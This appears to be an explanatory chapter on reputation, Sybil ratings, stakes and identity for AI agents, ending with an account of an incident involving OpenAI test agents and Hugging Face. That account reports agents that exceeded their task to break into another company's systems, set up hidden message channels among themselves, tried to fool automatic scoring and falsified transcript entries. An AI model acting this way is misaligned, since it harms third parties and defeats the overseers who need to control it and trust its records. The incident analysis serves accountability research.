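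Information about past conduct affects models differently. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a game in which a donor gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor can see how the recipient treated others earlier. Over several generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which cooperated more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date, but the experiment still shows that a visible record does not produce cooperation by itself.

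*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that shopping agents in a simulated online store tended to choose products with better ratings and more reviews, though the strength of this tendency varied sharply between models. Relying heavily on ratings helps an agent choose well if the ratings are honest, but it also makes the agent easy to manipulate with false ones.

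### ERC-8004

The largest public test of agent reputation so far is ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains that went live on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that can point to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings of agents. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

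*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. It covers only identity and reputation because the researchers found no validation registry operating on these chains.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
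| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a file. On BSC, most agents have a valid file, but one template describing a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain.

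### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The registry stores individual ratings and offers a function that averages them. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that such an average must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- *Commensurability*: the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- *Robustness*: a few false ratings cannot move the average wherever an attacker wants.
- *Groundedness*: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
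- *Economic soundness*: manipulating the score costs more than it brings in.

The registry met none of them. Reviewers can label their ratings with any word they like, and the standard sets no scale. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 had the label "revenues", so they apparently recorded income in dollars. For ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers used a scale up to 5 and others up to 100. The median was 4, and the average of 36.5 is meaningless because it mixes the two scales.

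Robustness fails because the registry accepts values of up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. To move the average to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating *v* for which (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1) = τ, and so

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. More honest ratings would not prevent this, since the attacker could just enter a larger negative number.

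Evidence of real interactions was almost entirely missing, and the little that reviewers declared was useless because anyone can fill in the proof-of-payment field and the registry does not check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a declaration came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402, a protocol for automatic payments on the web, uses for digital dollars. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but nobody can verify that from the record.

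The study compares the $0.0027 cost of submitting a rating on Base with the payments that agents there received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times as much. Manipulation is cheap by comparison, but 70 cents is a poor reward for fraud, so anyone who submitted thousands of ratings probably hoped for something other than these payments. The contractor, however, might win a client by raising its agent's beta score from 0.827 to 0.95, which would take 128 false reports and cost 35 cents at Base prices.

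### Who wrote the ratings

To find Sybils, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source. This is a reasonable first filter but not proof, because a cryptocurrency exchange also sends money to many unrelated customers from one account. The table therefore shows the percentage of reviewers who were suspicious, some of whom may be independent people.

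The largest groups are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them were never active again. On BSC, 20 reviewers funded from the same source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain.

In most cases, removing the flagged ratings left no ratings from which to compute a corrected score. On Base, 86.8% of rated agents lost all their ratings. Among agents that kept some, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC, so not all of this activity inflated scores. Much of it looks like the work of scripts that rated whatever agents they found.

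A very active reviewer can still be honest. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations, all made in the first eight hours. A single address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings for these agents. Common labels in the data include "liveness" and "reachability", and a monitoring service that checks whether agents are online would produce this pattern. Liu marks the address as a high-volume reviewer and explicitly does not accuse it of anything.

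The pattern has continued as the registry has grown. An updated edition of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains up to 1 September 2026. The reputation registry had 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses, and every rating on the Gnosis chain came from one address.

### The designers' position

ERC-8004's specification makes feedback public and leaves filtering and scoring to services outside the blockchain. It warns that an unfiltered average invites Sybil attacks, and the averaging function runs only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers. After sending their results to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and incorporating its comments, Xiong and colleagues still conclude that services to assess reviewers have yet to emerge and would have to start from the same unverified ratings. At least one firm, Helixa, already ignores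 the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this protects only clients who use Helixa.

The designers are right that a public record can be useful without being a final judgment. But filtering by reviewer helps only clients who already know which reviewers to trust. The second shop is new to this market and doesn't know, though it is the kind of client the standard was meant to serve.

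### Defences against false reviews

| Defence | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a paid interaction | reveals who buys from whom; excludes users of free services | payments between accounts of one owner; real clients who collude |
| Bounded ratings | little, once each label has a fixed scale | many false ratings at the maximum |
| Median instead of mean | hides rare but serious failures | false ratings that outnumber the honest ones |
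| Trusted raters | someone has to choose and check them; newcomers' experience does not count | a bribed or mistaken rater |
| Limits on trust flow | a fee for each payment; honest strangers may be unable to trade | losses up to the limit, possibly more than once |
| Proof of a unique human | an identity check for every person | rented credentials; real people who collude |

A registry that required *proof of a paid interaction* would have to check that the reviewer's money reached the rated agent before the review. This can be hard. In the data on Base, 668 of 669 ratings with an x402 payment number led to a single escrow account that holds money for many agents, so the payment alone is not enough to identify which agent it was for. Several agents may also share one account.

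Payments can also go in circles. Shen and colleagues describe a day in December 2025 when 2,544 x402 payments moved $103,687 on Base. A sum of $9,997 was repeatedly halved as recipients passed it on, and at least 42% of the day's volume was the same money counted more than once. A contractor that sends money to its own fake clients gets it back and loses only the transaction fees.

*Bounded ratings* stop the attack with one enormous number. If 100 is the highest possible rating, an attacker who wants to raise the average from *m* to τ needs

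*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

false ratings of 100, rounded up. For an agent with 10 ratings averaging 80, reaching 90 takes 10 of them. Real agents have so few ratings that, on all three chains, the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach 90.

With a *median*, the attacker needs about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would cost roughly 4 dollars at Base prices, a thousandfold increase but still cheap. Medians also don't suit outcomes that are simply right or wrong. Version 5.2 of the fraud-check agent would have a perfect median because it rates more than half of its claims correctly.

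Limits on how often one address may rate or register are a useful addition, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, but attackers get around them by opening more addresses. Shen and colleagues found 264,877 addresses on BSC that had registered an average of 1.2 agents each, so a limit per address would have made little difference there. On Avalanche, they found 54 addresses that had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Requiring proof of a human owner would not have stopped those registrations without a cap on agents per person. Shen and colleagues think registration fees would also fail on Avalanche, but this is less convincing because anyone registering 33 agents would have to pay 33 fees.

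*Trusted raters* are the simplest choice for the second shop. It can ask three familiar shops how the agent performed and ignore everyone else. But those shops may have made the same mistakes in checking the agent's ratings, and someone has to notice if one of them starts accepting money for good ratings.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money misplaced trust can put at risk, rather than trying to establish which reviews are genuine. Each agent's trust in another is expressed as a sum of money, called capacity, and an agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of agents with enough free capacity connects them.

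Suppose the second shop trusts the first shop up to 2,000 euros, and the first shop trusts the contractor up to 500. The second shop can then pay the contractor at most 500 euros through this chain. If the contractor creates 10,000 fake agents that trust one another with millions, the limit stays at 500, because every chain to the fake agents must pass through the link from the first shop. In general, honest agents cannot lose more at any moment than the total capacity they have extended to dishonest ones.

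A contract on the blockchain checks the chain, transfers the payment and reserves the capacity. If the buyer then reports a good result, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth as much as the payment. If the buyer reports a bad result, the reserved capacity is permanently lost. If the buyer reports nothing before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again, but the buyer gains no new link.

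In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed at the limit, whereas under two ordinary scoring rules it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The tests confirm that the program's behaviour matches the proof, but they do not show how large the limit would be in a real market, because the researchers fixed it before adding the fakes.

Processing a payment through a direct link costs about 4 to 21 US cents on Ethereum. That is at least 30 times the median x402 payment in Shen and colleagues' data, which was $0.0012, although a cheaper blockchain would reduce the fee. AgentValve also rejects some honest payments. In a network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transactions, it admitted 50 of 100 sample payments at its most generous settings, and 44 were impossible because the existing links could not carry them. In denser artificial networks, it admitted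 nearly all payments.

The limit caps how much can be lost at any one time, but total losses can exceed it over time. In the refund case, the shop learned of the mistake after two weeks. With a one-week feedback deadline, the capacity would have been freed by then, and a dishonest seller could have used it for another fraud. Good reports also add capacity, so a fraudster can behave well until the limit is high enough to be worth exploiting.

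Dishonest buyers can also give false bad reports, which destroy capacity between honest agents. They can do this only after paying honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a chain may have at most *H* links, the damage cannot exceed *H* − 1 times those payments. The bound counts payments before refunds, so a buyer who gets refunds may spend much less than it suggests. The system also depends on a few starting agents that someone has to choose and that must be honest.

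### Proof that a unique human stands behind an agent

Fake identities are useful for posting false reviews because one party can have thousands of them. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder can prove to a website that she has one without revealing who she is, and websites cannot link her visits to each other. A reputation registry could use this to accept only one rating of each agent per person, however many accounts that person opens.

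World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, identifies people by scanning their irises. Its AgentKit lets a person link an agent to her World ID. A website can then check that a unique human is behind the agent without learning her name. If she sends fifty agents, the website can treat them as one customer.

The drawback is that everyone who wants to take part has to pass an identity check. Many people will not want a company to scan their eyes, and in 2024 data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered the project to stop collecting such data. A government could issue credentials from its population register instead, but then people without papers could not get one. Everyone must also trust the issuer not to create credentials for people who don't exist.

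A credential proves that a reviewer exists, not that she is honest or independent. People can rent out their credentials, and the contractor could ask its twenty employees, who are all real, unique humans, to write one review each.

*Collusion among real clients* is even harder to detect. Suppose the contractor offers a 10% discount to every shop that leaves a top rating. The shops are real, have paid for real fraud checks, and each submit one rating within the permitted range, so their ratings would pass the checks on personhood, payment and range. If enough shops accepted, the median would also be false. Requiring reviewers to disclose discounts would help only if someone could punish those who didn't.

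The second shop can avoid much of this problem by sending the agent probe claims from its own files. This requires some fees and staff time, but no reviewer can influence the result, and the sample consists of claims the shop has received.

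## Making misconduct costly when an identity can be replaced

The second shop can use probe claims to check how well the fraud-check agent rates claims, but not whether the contractor will stay honest. The contractor could have an accomplice file a false claim, make the agent rate it as low risk, and share the refund. Reputation deters this if shops find out and stop sending work, because the contractor then loses future income. The contractor can weaken this deterrent through an *identity reset*, which means abandoning the agent's name and registering the same software under a new one that has no bad record.

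### What a reset costs

Suppose an established agent earns its operator 100 euros a month, while a new one earns 20 a month for six months and 100 after that. (All amounts in this section are invented unless a source is named.) An operator that replaces an established agent's identity with a new one then loses 6 × 80 = 480 euros in earnings. If registering a new name costs 1 euro, cheating and then switching identities is profitable whenever the cheating brings in more than 481 euros. A *stake* is a deposit that the operator loses if it cheats. A stake of 1,000 euros raises that threshold to 1,481 euros.

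In general, if *m* is the number of months it takes to rebuild a reputation, *E* and *N* are the monthly incomes of an established and a new agent, *c* is the reset fee and *S* is the stake, betrayal pays when the gain exceeds

*L* = *m*(*E* − *N*) + *c* + *S*

| Months to rebuild | Betrayal pays above, without a stake | With a stake of 1,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1,081 |
| 6 | 481 | 1,481 |
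| 12 | 961 | 1,961 |
| 24 | 1,921 | 2,921 |

The sum entrusted to the agent matters just as much. If a reputation takes six months to rebuild, an operator who can steal 400 euros has no reason to cheat. The shop needs a stake of at least 519 euros if the operator can steal 1,000, and at least 4,319 if the operator can steal the 4,800 euros of claim 7731. The sum has to include everything the operator could take before anyone notices. The shop took two weeks to discover the false refund, and ten false claims of 400 euros in that time would bring in 4,000.

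These thresholds assume that the shop discovers every fraud. If it discovers only half of them, the operator's expected loss with the stake falls from 1,481 euros to about 740. The shop must also hold the stake for longer than it takes to discover a fraud, or the fraud costs the operator only 481 euros.

### Newcomers pay for the distrust

The low income of new agents makes resetting an identity expensive, but honest newcomers earn the same low income. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a market can't avoid this loss to honest newcomers as long as new names are free and nothing ties them to a person.

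In their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can look up how the player using a name has acted under it, but not who that player is.

When players have permanent names, punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round is enough to keep nearly everyone cooperating. This doesn't work if players can freely replace their names, because a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

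A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players often cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheat who takes a new name must pay these dues again, so cheating no longer pays. The average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α)

instead of 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and if a quarter leave, it is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable set of strategies does substantially better.

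They found such dues in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a known buyer at once. People who traded playing cards online expected newcomers to send their cards first. These dues waste less than a slow start in which newcomers get only small jobs, because the established side gains what the newcomer loses. For example, if the shop pays a new agent less for the same work, it keeps the difference, but nobody gains if it sends the agent less work.

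An entry fee makes the dues explicit and lets others in the market trust newcomers from the first day. But a fee high enough to deter a rich operator from misconduct may exclude a poor one. In the example, protecting 4,800 euros without a stake would require a fee of about 4,320 euros, which a student with an excellent fraud-check agent might not be able to afford.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a free identifier that nobody can replace. An intermediary issues one to each person for each *arena*, such as an auction site. With a blind signature, the intermediary can certify the identifier without seeing it, much as personhood credentials hide their holder. People may still use replaceable names, but others will distrust those who do, because an honest person has no reason to avoid the permanent kind. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation. A broad arena gives people more to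 lose by cheating, but it also links activities that they may want to keep apart. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier per operator rather than per agent, since an operator could otherwise get a new identifier by creating another agent.

### A better reputation also increases the temptation

In practice, the operator's income and the money within its reach both grow with reputation, although they were independent in the example so far. Suppose the agent charges 2% of the money it handles, so that it earns 100 euros a month on 5,000. If a better reputation doubles its business, the operator loses 600 euros more income in a reset (1,080 instead of 480), but it can steal 5,000 euros more (10,000 instead of 5,000).

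*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It describes a reputation by its *level* (how good the ratings are) and its *maturity* (how much recent evidence supports them), both between 0 and 1. The business *v* that clients entrust to the agent grows with both. Raising either one adds more business when the other is high, so a perfect score from only two clients attracts little work.

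In each round, the agent (or whoever controls it) chooses between honest work and a one-time betrayal. Honest work brings in

*fv* − *akv* − *c*(*q*)

where *f* is the fee per euro handled, *k* is the stake per euro, *a* is the cost of having a euro locked up, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of delivering quality *q*. Better quality earns better ratings and so more business later. Betrayal brings in

(*θ* − *k*)*v* − *r*

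where *θ* is the share of the money that the agent can steal and *r* is the direct cost of a reset. After a reset, the agent continues from a low level and a low maturity.

The *temptation* is the value of betrayal minus the value of honest work, including all future income. A future round counts for β times as much as the one before it, with β below 1. If reputation changes very slowly and there is no stake, temptation rises with reputation when

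*θ* > *f* / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the present value of charging the fee forever. In many of their calculations, Gatta and colleagues assume that the agent can steal 70% of the money and earns a fee of 6%. With β = 0.9, the future fees are worth 60%, less than the 70% it can steal, so a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting. With β = 0.95, they are worth 120%, so a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. Temptation may rise but still be below zero, in which case betrayal does not yet pay.

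A stake reduces what a cheat can keep, but it also ties up honest operators' money. An operator who has to lock up 4,319 euros cannot use it for anything else. Future business then earns less, so operators have less reason to invest in the quality that would attract it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. They also suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses.

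If locking up money is expensive enough (*a* > 1 − β), a higher stake can increase the temptation of a very busy agent. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case where reputation does not change, the higher stake never makes an honest agent dishonest as long as the cost of the stake stays below the fee.

| Finding | How they established it |
|---|---|
| A better or more mature reputation never makes an identity less valuable | proof for the whole model |
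| Temptation can rise with reputation | proof under sufficient conditions; the simple formula holds only for very slow changes |
| Losing the whole record deters more than keeping the name with a bad mark | proof if expectations about future income are the same in both cases; calculations generally agree when they differ |
| A higher stake never raises the quality that honest agents choose, and may lower it | proof for agents that always stay honest |
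| A higher stake leaves fewer situations in which betrayal pays | proof that their number never grows in the limiting case; otherwise calculations for chosen values |

The third finding seems to contradict the idea that resets help cheats, because an agent that resets after a betrayal loses a long record that would still have attracted some clients. But the comparison leaves out a harsher punishment, which is possible if clients can recognise the operator behind any name and refuse to deal with that operator again.

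The calculations show how the incentives interact but don't estimate their size in a real market. Gatta and colleagues chose the fee, the stealable share and the other values themselves, and leave a comparison with market data to later work. Their simple formula becomes less accurate as each new rating is given more weight. The model also leaves out honest mistakes and assumes that every betrayal forfeits the full stake, so it doesn't address how to prove that someone cheated.

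### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

In this model, someone weighs future losses against present gains. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that an AI agent gives reputation anything to hold on to. They argue that reputation works for humans because a person persists, remembers, suffers from exclusion and can't cheaply become somebody else. Agents built on language models lack these properties in four respects:

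- *Replaceable parts.* The operator can change the model, instructions or tools behind an established name.
- *A changeable character.* The agent plays a role that a new prompt can alter, and the role can drift in long conversations.
- *Removable memory.* The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been in a "virtual jail", it may apologise and promise to improve, but the lesson disappears when the context is reset.
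- *Cheap copies.* An operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one in seconds. Someone else can imitate a trusted agent by querying it many times, then run a modified copy.

A dishonest agent could also build a good record in hours rather than months, then exploit it. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation scores do active harm, because clients entrust more to highly rated agents and because the scores shift blame away from operators.

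One proposal would replace reputation with constraints set in advance. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so any change would trigger a new evaluation. While the agent runs, software would compare its actions with its declared specification and restrict or stop the agent if they differ.

Part of their case overstates earlier theorems. They write that Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when new names are free, but that paper found that much of it survives, though this leaves newcomers worse off. They also state that no reputation function for agents can be proof against Sybil identities. The theorem they cite covers only symmetric functions, which treat all agents alike, and not systems such as EigenTrust and AgentValve, which start from a few chosen agents.

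A more basic reply is that the sanction can fall on the operator. It doesn't need to deter the fraud-check agent, because the contractor decides whether to cheat and loses the 480 euros. Hu and colleagues accept this for services with an identifiable operator, which they say today's commercial model services have, but object that it works less well as agents delegate to other agents. The person at the end of the chain may then be blamed for something they hardly understood or controlled. Some agents may have no principal, such as abandoned agents that keep running or agents that control their own money.

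Hu and colleagues expect more such cases. They cite examples but give no figures on how common these are. They also discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own, which would guarantee a responsible owner. For now, the shop can refuse to deal with an agent that has no known operator, or demand a stake. If nobody responded to the threat of losing the stake, it would no longer deter misconduct, but it would still compensate the shop.

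A record can also help predict behaviour when it deters nobody. A car model's accident history helps buyers choose, even though it can't deter the car. But Hu and colleagues argue that changes to an agent's model and memory make past results a poor guide. Keeping separate results for each version reduces this problem. Those results gave the shop a useful warning about version 5.2 of the fraud-check agent, whether or not the score affected the agent's behaviour.

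*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that pools ratings from independent observers and gives older ratings less weight. In a field study of 5,000 agents, its rating scale distinguished between agents. This suggests that such ratings are informative, though telling agents apart is easier than predicting how they will behave after an update.

An agent's past behaviour does not reliably predict planned betrayal. The contractor can have its agent rate every claim correctly until its accomplice asks for 4,800 euros. It is therefore reasonable to use records to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but protection against fraud has to come from limits, stakes and liability.

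The shop already uses constraints set in advance: the 1,000-euro limit and Tomas's approval. They limit the damage from a wrong rating, but the shop can't use them to find out which of two contractors makes fewer mistakes. The proposed link to the configuration also needs exceptions. Hu and colleagues include memory in the configuration, and the fraud-check agent stores a note after every claim, so it would need a new evaluation each time. They acknowledge that the right level of detail is an open question. Their design also resets an agent's reputation after a change, so it still relies on reputation. Constraints are therefore better seen as an addition to reputation than as a replacement for it.

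### Stakes, insurance, liability and limits on identities

| Measure | What a cheat loses | What honest operators pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | the deposit | the use of the money while it is locked up | someone has to decide when to forfeit it |
| Insurance | cheap cover, or any cover | premiums | the insurer bears the loss, so the operator may take less care |
| Operator liability | damages, which can exceed any stake | legal advice, and often insurance | the operator must be known, solvent and within reach of a court |
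| Transfer ban | the chance to sell a good name or buy one | a lower price when they sell the business | people can hand over the key or sell the whole company |
| Entry limit | an easy way back under a new name | a fee or an identity check | fees shut out poor operators; cheats can borrow other people's identities |

Friedman and Resnick point out that a stake, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. In the refund case, the authority would also have to distinguish fraud from error. Version 5.2 got 8 of 50 claims wrong. If the contractor lost a stake of 1,000 euros for each error, it would lose 8,000 euros for honest work that earns it 100 euros a month. The contract should therefore make the contractor forfeit its stake only for acts that it controls and someone can prove, such as reporting a false version number or taking a payment from the person who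 filed the claim.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents that start without assets could stake their reputation as collateral, with damage to it as the penalty for default. Honest agents would not have to lock up money, but victims would receive nothing, and the stake would add nothing to the formula above, which already includes the income lost with a reputation.

Insurance compensates the victim even if the operator is bankrupt. Raising premiums after a loss can also discourage misconduct, but only if the insurer can recognise an operator that returns under a new name. Hu and colleagues note that insurers don't yet have the actuarial methods to price the risks of AI agents.

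Operator liability suits the contractor best. The contractor is a known company with a contract, so the shop can sue it for the full 4,800 euros without making it lock up 4,319 euros beforehand. The shop could ask for proof of insurance in case the contractor can't pay. If the shop can't identify an operator, it has to combine a stake with a low limit on the sum it entrusts.

Someone can also escape a bad record by buying an identity with a good one, which a ban on transfers is meant to prevent. Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can sell the token that represents it. Someone with a history of fraud could then take over a name with hundreds of honest ratings, and clients who look only at the score would trust the buyer from the first day.

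Yet the ability to sell a name can also encourage honesty. An operator about to retire has no future income to lose, so he has no reason to protect his reputation until he retires unless he can sell the name. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis with this result. In another of his models, skilled sellers pass their names on to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless.

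A ban would also be hard to enforce, because the seller can privately hand over the agent's key. A better rule for most markets is to allow sales but record them publicly and start a new profile on the day of the sale. The retiring operator can still sell his client list and software, but he gets less for the name because its buyer must earn part of the trust again.

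## Tracing responsibility after a harmful action

The shop can recover the 4,800 euros from the contractor only if it can show that the fraud-check agent caused the loss. The mistake could also lie with the shop's own assistant, Tomas, or whoever decided that a refund of this size needed no further check.

### The order of an investigation

An investigator should work back from the payment to the people behind it:

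1. *Preserve the records.* The shop stops automatic deletion and copies the logs, the approval message and the assistant's memory. The contractor saves version 5.1 with its settings. If the assistant might repeat the mistake, the shop suspends its right to pay but does not delete it.
2. *Link the action to a credential.* This is the token or login under which the payment went out.
3. *Link the credential to an agent version*, and to an instance if the log has one.
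4. *Link the agent to its operator and its principal.*
5. *Separate human decisions from AI steps.* This includes decisions from months earlier, such as who set the payment limit and who chose the model.
6. *Find the decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the harm.
7. *Assign the duty to answer*, using the law, the contract and the job descriptions.

Finding the decisive error is harder than the earlier lookups, because logs don't show what would have happened without that error. The investigator has to rerun the claim with one thing changed, or make a judgement.

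The table applies the procedure to the two invented logs of the refund.

| Step | Shared-account log | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Records | four lines under "maria" | event record, saved message, version numbers |
| Credential | Maria's login | a token under grant 118, and Tomas's own login |
| Agent version | unknown; there may have been no agent | assistant 2.3, fraud-check agent 5.1 |
| Operator and principal | unknown | the shop, for Maria; the contractor, for the shop |
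| Human decisions | "manager approval: yes", possibly text from the assistant | Tomas approved after three seconds without opening the file |
| Decisive error | impossible to locate | depends on what the carrier's record showed at 09:14 |
| Duty to answer | Maria, by default | the contractor, the shop or both |

With the shared-account log, the investigation stalls at the third step. The shop can check other sources, such as the messaging service's records or the contractor's own log, but that may take days.

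With the full record, the investigator can trace the harm to the decisive error. Suppose the contractor saved the carrier's answer. If it was "delivered", version 5.1 had the one fact that would have shown the claim to be false, and its rating was wrong. If it was "in transit" because the driver's scanner had not yet sent its data, the rating was reasonable, and the weak point was the shop's practice of paying before the carrier had finished looking for the parcel.

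Even in the first version, a correct rating would have stopped the payment, and so would Tomas if he had opened the file and found the delivery record. Picking the earliest error is a convention, and it singles out the contractor even though the whole purpose of Tomas's approval was to catch other people's errors.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but states that the company did not know which model powered it. Its staff had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The number of actions, spread across many short-lived machines, showed that the attacker was an agent system, but not who was operating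 it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not know the agents were its own either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour by agents on its internal systems, though there was no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face.

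The link emerged on 20 July, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents were using, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Three things then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them.
- The name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
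- The same outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

One stolen credential would have been weak evidence, since two thieves can hold the same one, but the three matches together made coincidence very unlikely. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out the irony that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack by asking for a routine precaution. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July.

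No agent had identified itself. Both companies relied on traces the agents had left, and could combine those traces only because they talked to each other.

### Telling 1,200 agents apart

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

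These agents chose their own handles, often based on the task they were working on, such as PHASEONE10841. Anyone on the board could post under any handle, and METR was at first unsure whether each handle belonged to a single agent.

To identify which agent had written a given message, the investigators searched for the action that produced it in about 1,300 *transcripts*, the records of what each agent reasoned and did. A sample of 100 messages suggested that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Handles were mostly consistent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

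The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. METR found only small and obvious tests of this trick, but cannot rule out subtler ones.

On 13 July one of the agents reported that it had accidentally posted as another, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Nobody had vouched for the keys, so a signature showed only that the holder of a given key had written the message. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

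Access to the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to its timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR's account is better supported, though stated reasoning is not certain proof of a motive.

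### The human decisions before the attack

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in a test program. Still, people had made several decisions that mattered.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities. It had also given many test runs the same credential for the server where the agents later exchanged messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using that server as a message board. The staff on call advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary.

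In early July the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the known flaws, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of signals the company missed or failed to act on.

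This part of the record comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the outside review concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI openly acknowledges several mistakes in its report, but outsiders know much more about what the agents did than about why people let them continue.

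METR had earlier called for investigations that go further. It wants independent researchers to examine which training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### What a verifiable identity would have changed

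Inside OpenAI, a separate credential for each agent would have let staff immediately trace a message or server change to a single run. If OpenAI had issued the agents' signing keys, their signatures would also have proved who was posting.

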